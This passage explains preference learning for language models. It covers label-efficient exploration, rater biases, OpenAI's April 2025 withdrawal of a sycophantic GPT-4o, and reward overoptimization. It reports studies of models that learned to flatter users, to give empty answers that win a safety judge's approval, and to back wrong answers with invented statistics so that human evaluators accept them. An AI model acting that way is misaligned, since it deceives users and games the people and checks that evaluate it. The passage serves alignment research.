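up to constant and logarithmic factors. The reward range affects only the second term, which hardly grows with T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

That is true eventually, but it can take a very large number of comparisons. For rewards between −5 and 5, κ is about 22,000. With ten features, the first term overtakes the second only after about a trillion comparisons, if we ignore the unstated constants. The algorithm did much better in simulations than this suggests, beating its rivals within 2,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the same improvement is possible in tasks with many steps, but the bound for bandits doesn't settle this.

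Another solution is to record how long the rater takes, since people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the model used in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025), two options whose rewards differ by 5 take 39% as long to judge as a tie, and two that differ by 6 take 33%. Response times therefore still distinguish gaps that the choices barely distinguish. For rewards that are weighted sums, using these times makes the error grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the reward. Recording them takes no extra human time, but the system must separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading, which is harder for long texts than for pictures. The paper's experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data.

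### Four assumptions about the rater

**The learner knows the choice rule.** If the learner overestimates the rater's consistency by the same factor everywhere, all the estimated gaps shrink in proportion and the best policy stays the same. Mistakes that affect large and small gaps differently can lead the learner to choose a worse policy. Suppose a robot carries trays, and a fast delivery is worth 1 point more than an ordinary one and a dropped tray is worth 5 less. The rater answers at random 10% of the time, but the learner assumes the plain Bradley-Terry formula. It estimates the gain from speed at 0.89 and the loss from a dropped tray at only 2.8. A route with an 80% chance of a fast delivery and a 20% chance of a drop loses 0.2 points on average compared with an ordinary delivery, but the learner expects to gain 0.14 and takes it.

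Real raters deviate in more complicated ways. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed setting for people's rationality can't describe choices that depend systematically on context.

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. If the delivery robot's customers also care about punctuality, a reward based only on parcels and collisions is wrong. The interface may never detect this error, because it consults the rater only when the candidates give different answers, and they can all give the same wrong one. Adding features reduces this risk but raises d, and the number of comparisons grows with d².

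The proof assumes that a rater's standard doesn't change, because the interface stores its estimates and doesn't check them again. But the people who taught a robot to fold shorts began to judge wrinkles once the folds were reliable, which would have made stored estimates out of date. The proof also assumes that different raters share one standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies the same assumption in the usual model.

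The proof assumes that errors are independent. The interface needs *m* separate answers about the same pair, but a person who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it. If she does, an option that she should prefer 73% of the time gets a win rate of 0% or 100%, and the interface records the largest gap it allows. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a shortcut in which a rater ranks many copies of two runs at once. Asking different people doesn't remove every shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that labeling conditions can shift people's overall preferences even when each person answers independently.

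### What survives a biased rater

The theorem can still hold when the rater is systematically biased. If the rater's choices follow a different reward among the candidates, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for that reward with the same amount of data. If the bias changes the value of any run by at most *b*, a policy within ε of the best under the rater's reward is within ε + 2*b* of the best under the true reward. More comparisons reduce ε but not *b*.

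The results on lopsided comparisons also still hold, because they concern how precisely a learner can recover whatever reward underlies the choices, but the policy is no longer guaranteed to be good by the true standard. Removing inconsistent raters is not a neutral correction, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that it reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

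A bias that affects only some situations is especially hard to detect. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound showing that, in this case, a learner with a limited number of questions can't reliably distinguish a true reward from a false one that gives the same biased answers. The bound no longer applies if the learner has a "calibration oracle" that directs its questions to the situations where the answers would reveal the difference. For a delivery robot whose raters can't see damage inside a parcel, reports from customers who open fragile parcels could serve as the oracle.

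## Matching 200,000 preference labels with fewer than 20,000

Theoretical bounds on the number of comparisons leave out constants, so only experiments can show how many labels a language model needs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a model trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. The labels came from a program that imitates human raters.

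### How preference labels train a language model

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text. They then train it to imitate good answers, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*, and usually follow this with preference training.

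Training a language model on human preferences follows the method that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games, with pairs of responses to the same prompt in place of video clips. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

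In *offline* training, raters label a single batch of responses, all from the starting model. They can work whenever they like, and developers can reuse the labels. But the labels become less relevant as the model improves, which happened in Pong. In *online* training, raters compare responses from the current model, and developers update it before collecting the next labels. The labels stay relevant, but raters have to be available throughout.

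### The Gemma experiment

Asghari and colleagues started from a version of Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, and collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final score, the *win rate*. This is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

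| Method | Model that writes the responses | When the model changes | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | After every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current model | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | Current model | After every 64 labels | Most informative two of 16 |

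The periodic method retrains from the starting model each time, which takes more computing as the intervals get shorter. The two online methods avoid this by slightly adjusting the existing models.

### A small push upwards

After each batch of choices, the online methods update the reward model and then the language model. When the language model learns from a response Y paired with another response Y′, the strength and direction of the adjustment depend on

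signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes Y more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose P is 0.7. Without ε, the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The constant ε is a small positive number, which Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. If it is 0.02 (an invented value), the signals become +0.22 and −0.18.

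Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while and then made it much worse. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change prevents the collapse. One plausible reason is that making a bad response less probable doesn't determine which responses become more probable, and after many such steps those responses may be nonsense. The researchers also tried two other fixes, going back to a version from before the collapse and making smaller updates, but both gave lower win rates than the nudge.

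The language model also learns from pairs that no rater has seen. It writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The language model then learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as well as from the labelled pair. For 64 more prompts, which have no labels, it learns only from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

### Choosing which pair to ask about

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. To pick a useful one, the program needs an estimate of how uncertain its reward model is about each pair. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single number, so a predicted 50% chance that one response is preferred to another could mean that the two are equally good or that the model has learned nothing about responses of that kind.

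Asghari and colleagues therefore used an *epistemic neural network*, a network that represents how uncertain its predictions are. They added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each small network has a fixed part with random values and a part that learns from the labels. For responses similar to those in earlier comparisons, the learning parts can correct for the random ones, so the 100 predictions move closer together, but they remain spread out for unfamiliar responses. The program requests a label for the pair for which P varies most across the 100 networks.

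In one of their examples, the task is to classify a remark about getting water from fruit and vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The predictions below are invented to show the calculation.

| Pair | Half of the networks predict | The other half predict | Average | Variance |
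|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "positive" or "Neutral." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The average is the same for both pairs, so it can't show which one to ask about. A choice between the first two answers would teach the model almost nothing, because they mean the same thing. A choice between the other two would show whether raters accept "neutral" when the prompt offers only two options, and it would contradict the predictions of half the networks. A pair for which all 100 networks predict 0.95 also has zero variance, and the rater would probably confirm that prediction.

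*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, used this kind of network and found that choosing queries by uncertainty greatly reduced the number needed. The method improved only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

### What each part contributed

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues plot how much each part of the method contributes but don't give numbers, so we can't divide the tenfold gain exactly. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, concludes from the curves that periodic and plain online training help but don't match the information-directed method.

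The periodic method first retrains the model after 25,600 labels, so it can't have contributed anything at 20,000. Until then, it collects the same labels as offline training. The early gain must therefore come from frequent updates and the choice of pairs.

The benefit of frequent updates also depended on other parts of the method. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than one trained offline. The extra layers in the information-directed reward model don't seem to explain its advantage, because adding such layers didn't help the other methods.

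### A forecast of a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that 1 million labels would match 1 billion labels in offline training. They did not measure this. They fitted a curve to the results of each method and extended it:

win rate = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster as labels accumulate.

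The forecast is sensitive to b. Going from 20,000 to 1 million labels is a 50-fold increase, and going from 200,000 to 1 billion is a 5,000-fold increase. These have the same effect only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training, since 50^2.2 is roughly 5,000. If the ratio were 1.8, 1 million labels would match about 230 million offline labels, a 230-fold gain rather than a 1,000-fold one.

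The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up. A 2024 study cited by Asghari and colleagues found little improvement from much more preference data, so this is a real possibility.

### A rater that never tires

The simulated rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Asghari and colleagues used a model much larger than Gemma so that the rater's preferences would be complex, as people's are. Like the noisy simulated rater in *B-Pref*, it chooses between responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the one it scores lower.

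But the simulator satisfies the assumptions of independent errors, a fixed standard and a known choice rule, which human raters often break. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may also favour long answers or fluent but wrong ones. It recommends calibration tasks and regular audits to catch drifting standards.

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could answer consistently, so checking their consistency wouldn't reveal the problem. If the program treats such raters as one person, its 100 networks may all predict a probability near 50%. It would then stop selecting those pairs for rating without detecting the different groups.

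Prolonged stress is one hypothesized cause of the shared shifts in judgment that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes, but most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than from people who compare responses. Online training would make such a shift harder to notice, because the responses change at the same time as the raters. Developers could show raters some old pairs again to tell these changes apart, but this would take extra labels.

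Using fewer labels also gives each rater more influence. Someone who carelessly labels 2,000 pairs supplies 1% of a set of 200,000 but 10% of a set of 20,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses one response, which is to choose which raters to ask as well as which pairs to show them.

### Studies that favour different pairs, or random ones

Other researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, while Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in reward. Shen and colleagues base their choice on *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity. If the reward depends on one feature with an unknown weight, the information in a comparison is

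P(1 − P)·d²

where d is how much the two responses differ in that feature. If the weight is actually 1, the information is 0 when d is 0, about 0.20 when d is 1, 0.44 when d is 2.4, and 0.17 when d is 5. The information is therefore greatest at a moderate difference, and lopsided comparisons again teach little. With several features, a near-tie can still be informative if the responses differ in ways that cancel out, because it shows how raters trade one quality against another.

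In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got their best results from pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality. Thirty language models wrote the responses, and another judged them. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs produced better models than 60,000 random ones. But a rule similar to the one in the Gemma experiment, which picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, raised the average score on four benchmarks by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs.

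The two results may be compatible because the labels serve different purposes. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so a clear contrast between the good and bad responses helps. In the Gemma experiment, the uncertain pairs trained the reward model, and the language model also learned from pairs with a large predicted gap. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models instead, the uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones. Their methods also saved far fewer labels, needing about 40,000 to match the full dataset.

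In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against choosing queries. They trained four small language models with online DPO, choosing prompts for which the model's responses were uncertain and then pairs of responses with a large predicted gap. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 49.0% with chosen pairs and 54.7% with random ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses already vary enough.

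Selection did sometimes prevent a collapse. When the smallest Gemma model learned to avoid harmful answers, random pairs reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by almost ten percentage points on average with one judge, while chosen pairs left it unchanged. The three runs behind that average differed widely. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, which did not use a set of networks to measure uncertainty about reward, so their result doesn't directly contradict the Gemma experiment.

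The number of available labels may also matter. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that adaptive selection clearly beats random choice when human labels are scarce.

Choosing among 16 responses has a further limit, because the model has to write a good response before a rater can prefer it. If a very good response appears once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 1.6% chance that the 16 will include one. Some researchers therefore add a bonus that encourages the model to write unusual responses. However, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proved that a common form of this bonus has no effect under the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Under some related penalties, it even favours responses that the original model already writes often. The paper's corrected version favours rare ones.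 *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a larger bonus to comparisons that differ from those that raters have already labelled. Both methods improved on earlier ones in tests with language models.

### Fewer labels but nearly as much text

In the Gemma experiment, the information-directed method needs about a tenth as many labels as offline training but generates only about a fifth fewer responses. For each label, it generates about 32 responses, 16 to the labelled prompt and 16 to an extra prompt without a label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training generates about four per label, two for the rater and two for updating the language model, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

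Choosing which pairs to label can also take a lot of computation. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one round of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds when pairs were chosen at random. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses from all 30 models before choosing two for each prompt, and they say their method mainly reduces annotation.

If each comparison takes a human rater one minute, making 180,000 fewer would still save 3,000 hours. But the chosen pairs might take longer to judge, and training would have to wait for people to finish each of about 313 batches. The label count also excludes the judgments used for tuning. If people made those too, each test of a model on the 1,000 tuning prompts would require 1,000 more comparisons.

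### A high win rate with empty answers

Two models with the same win rate in the Gemma experiment may not be equally useful, because the same simulator supplied the labels and calculated the win rates. A model that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have scored well. Asghari and colleagues show a question about walking speed that the offline model gets wrong and the information-directed model gets right, but they chose it as an extreme example.

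Melikidze and colleagues also tested their models on tasks with correct answers. One of their two new selection methods raised the score on a preference benchmark from 0.083 to 0.364, but raised the score on school mathematics only from 0.758 to 0.798. The mathematics score had less room to rise, but the preference score alone would have been a misleading measure of the model's improvement.

Oh and colleagues found a much worse mismatch when they trained the small Gemma model with a judge designed to detect unsafe answers. Its responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%, presumably because an empty answer contains nothing harmful. Another model, trained with a weak judge, was asked what naphthalene does and insisted that an election had not been rigged. Human raters would probably reject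 both answers, though they sometimes accept flattery.

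## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and other errors learned from raters

People sometimes rate a chatbot's answer higher when it goes along with a user's false statement than when it corrects the statement. A model trained on such ratings can develop *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users when it should correct or caution them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that was so noticeably sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

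### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

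OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

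The combined model then generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

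The trial with users was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who enjoyed flattery could reward it in training and then approve of it again in the trial. Von Osten's lessons with Clever Hans had the same weakness, since he both rewarded the horse and judged its answers.

### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI has records of the dates, the new reward signal, the test results and the decision to release. It inferred the cause, as it indicates with phrases like "early assessment" and "we believe". It thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. To test either explanation,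 OpenAI would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn, and it reports no such experiment.

OpenAI was even more cautious about memory, having seen cases where it made sycophancy worse but no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) later provided some evidence by testing 14 models on messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This makes memory a plausible contributor to the April 2025 flattery, though the study did not test the models or memory system in use then.

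### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Even a slight bias in the thumbs data could have done harm. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare two equally well-written answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the belief. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time.
2. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives agreeing answers a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.
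3. Training makes high-reward answers more common. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β is larger when training pushes harder for reward and cares less about staying close to the original model.
4. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the estimate of 0.20 more precise, so the model becomes more reliably wrong.

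If the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, the third step has this effect:

| Optimisation strength β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters' preference stays at 55% in every row. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited labels and a perfectly fitted reward model, so the bias can't be due to a shortage of data. A starting model that rarely agrees with the falsehood has some protection. If it agrees only 0.1% of the time, a β of 10 raises the share to just 0.7%.

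Even when most raters favour agreement, the reward model may not, because the reward depends on how lopsided their choices are. Suppose that the agreeing answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each of nine corrections but only 1% against a tenth, which is exceptionally clear. It still wins 54% overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. An occasional very good correction can therefore outweigh many narrow preferences for agreement, provided that the model can produce one and raters recognise it.

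Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N* sampling. Larger values of N made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. Optimisation thus amplifies whichever tendency the reward already has, which for most of these questions was to favour correcting the user.

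### Why more labels cure carelessness but not bias

Imagine two panels that each compare a correct answer with a flattering one. The careless panel guesses nine times out of ten and judges properly the tenth time, so each of its labels is right with probability 0.55. The members of the other panel pay attention but lean slightly towards flattery, so each of their labels is right with probability 0.45. A majority vote then gives the correct answer this often:

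| Labels | Careless panel | Panel that leans towards flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With one label, the careless and attentive panels are hard to tell apart. With a thousand, the careless panel is almost always right because its raters err in both directions and their errors cancel out. The attentive panel is almost always wrong because its raters' errors are in the same direction and add up.

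Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't expose the problem either. In both panels, two raters give the same answer 50.5% of the time. If the raters who lean towards flattery chose the flattering answer more often, say 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time and look like the better panel.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides good evidence for the left-hand column. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as the source of truth and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true score they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Ignoring the fitted constants, this means that going from 3,000 labels to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. When they randomly flipped a third of the labels, the score still grew in the same way, although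 the curve fitted slightly less well. The experiment doesn't bear on the right-hand column, because every label came from a program and the flips were independent.

### How much raters really favour agreement

The first large study of this question was *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). It first tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. Newer models still had the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a stated opinion led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

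Sharma and colleagues then looked for the source in 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic's raters had compared. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the invented 55% above is in a realistic range.

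They also used 266 common misconceptions to test a reward model that Anthropic used in training Claude 2. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-rated of 4,096 attempts.

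Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds, biased feedback and repeating a user's mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But with best-of-N sampling against the same reward model, responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

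Bhattacharjee and colleagues think even the preference needs qualifying, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They graded how much responses endorsed the user's claims in three collections of human comparisons, and recorded whether each claim was valid. The overall figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The other rows give the same difference for two kinds of claim.

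| Claims | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The first column comes from the same collection that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Much of the preference for agreement in that collection was for agreeing with claims that warranted it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn to favour agreement in general, including with claims that don't warrant it.

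Chatbot Arena is a public website where people submit their own questions and vote on the answers. Its voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. The comparison doesn't prove the conjecture, because the three collections also differ in their questions, instructions and models.

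### A true score that rises and then falls

Training can also go wrong when every label is right, because the learner finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, as happened in Pong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and define the true score. It labelled 100,000 pairs without error, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of these. A language model then optimised its answers against a small reward model, while the large one tracked their true quality. The small model's score kept climbing, but the true score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed

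true score = d × (a − b·d)

where a and b are constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when one picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 brings it down to 1.16. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

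More labels help against this kind of error. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that, more data raised the true scores and reduced their decline. Stopping early also helps, and the work of Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the model's distance from the original, measured by the divergence itself, grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. But the simulated rater in both experiments is right by definition, so this advice doesn't address mistakes that real raters share.

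### Answers that were wrong but convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval could make people worse at judging it. The model answered two-option questions about long stories and wrote short programs. For each task, people judged its answers to 250 questions from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Participants earned a bonus for correct judgments.

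For the stories, one version of the training used a reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers, and the other used one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple checks that the students tended to run. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers as correct.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
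|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp, they did well on what the evaluators could see. In the task-specific story condition, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and to argue consistently for one option. The programs that the trained model wrote were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that the students wrote.

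A later re-examination weakened the finding considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that training had cut off the stories after fewer than 500 tokens, although they averaged about 5,000. In about 86–88% of cases, the text that was left was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to persuade, not to answer correctly.

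Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time using full stories and a newer model that could reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human part. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

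Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers cut long texts for lack of computing power, and that a reward model without the story is a fair imitation of a rater with no time to read it. The second argument has some merit, since reading 5,000 tokens takes perhaps fifteen minutes and the evaluators had three. But Wen's team had presented the setup as ordinary practice without mentioning the missing text. Their evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the experiment doesn't show how often normal training produces such models. It suggests we should expect them when neither the model nor its judge can find out what is true.

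### Tired, hurried and disagreeing raters

Raters go wrong for different reasons, and a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another.

Fatigue is the least studied of these problems. If tired raters click at random, more labels will average out their errors, but if they fall back on an easy rule, such as choosing the longer answer, they add a bias that more labels won't remove. None of these experiments tracked how accuracy changes over a working day, so shorter shifts and repeated test pairs are sensible but unproven precautions.

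Giving raters more time might reduce errors made in haste, but Wen and colleagues' experiment didn't test this. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit produced the official answers to its story questions, but the experiment didn't compare hurried and unhurried judgments of the same arguments. A little extra effort was not enough on the programming task. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

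A vote among several people, such as the five who judged each of Sharma and colleagues' pairs of answers about misconceptions, helps correct occasional mistakes. Raters who understand the question differently need clearer instructions instead. Such instructions may help explain why Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement. Its designers recruited people from five countries to study differing values. But its questions and responses were also different, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

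The clearest evidence about instructions comes from a reward model rather than from people. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. This addition required no extra labels, and with it the Claude 2 reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers.

The instructions given to an AI judge can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges grade answers for qualities such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small model on the grades. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than with instructions that played those qualities down. They had picked qualities likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen ones sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Still, replacing human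 raters with an AI judge clearly doesn't guarantee that the bias toward agreement will go away.

### Raters who cannot tell

Missing expertise is harder to fix, because a rater who doesn't know the answer has to judge mostly by how the response sounds. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a helpful correction to a persuasive falsehood, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters didn't hold the false beliefs, so their mistakes didn't come from defending their own opinions.

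Hiring expert raters should help, but there is little direct evidence. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew how to program and were still fooled, and the experiment included no more skilled group for comparison. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that ordinary users had missed, but this is one anecdote, and their judgment was of little use because the company overruled it.

AI assistance may also help raters catch errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how to train a model that points out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and recorded them, keeping only those that an existing AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Because the contractors knew where each bug was, they could judge with much less guesswork whether a new critic had found it. But people still graded the overall quality of the critiques, so a critic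 could in principle learn to impress them with confident complaints about harmless code.

Some raters know enough to judge but give too much credit for length or confidence. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer answers of lower quality. A developer who knows about such a bias can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example with a 55% preference, the penalty is exactly 0.20 per agreeing answer, which keeps the share of such answers at 30% however strongly the model is optimized for the reward. They didn't test this penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

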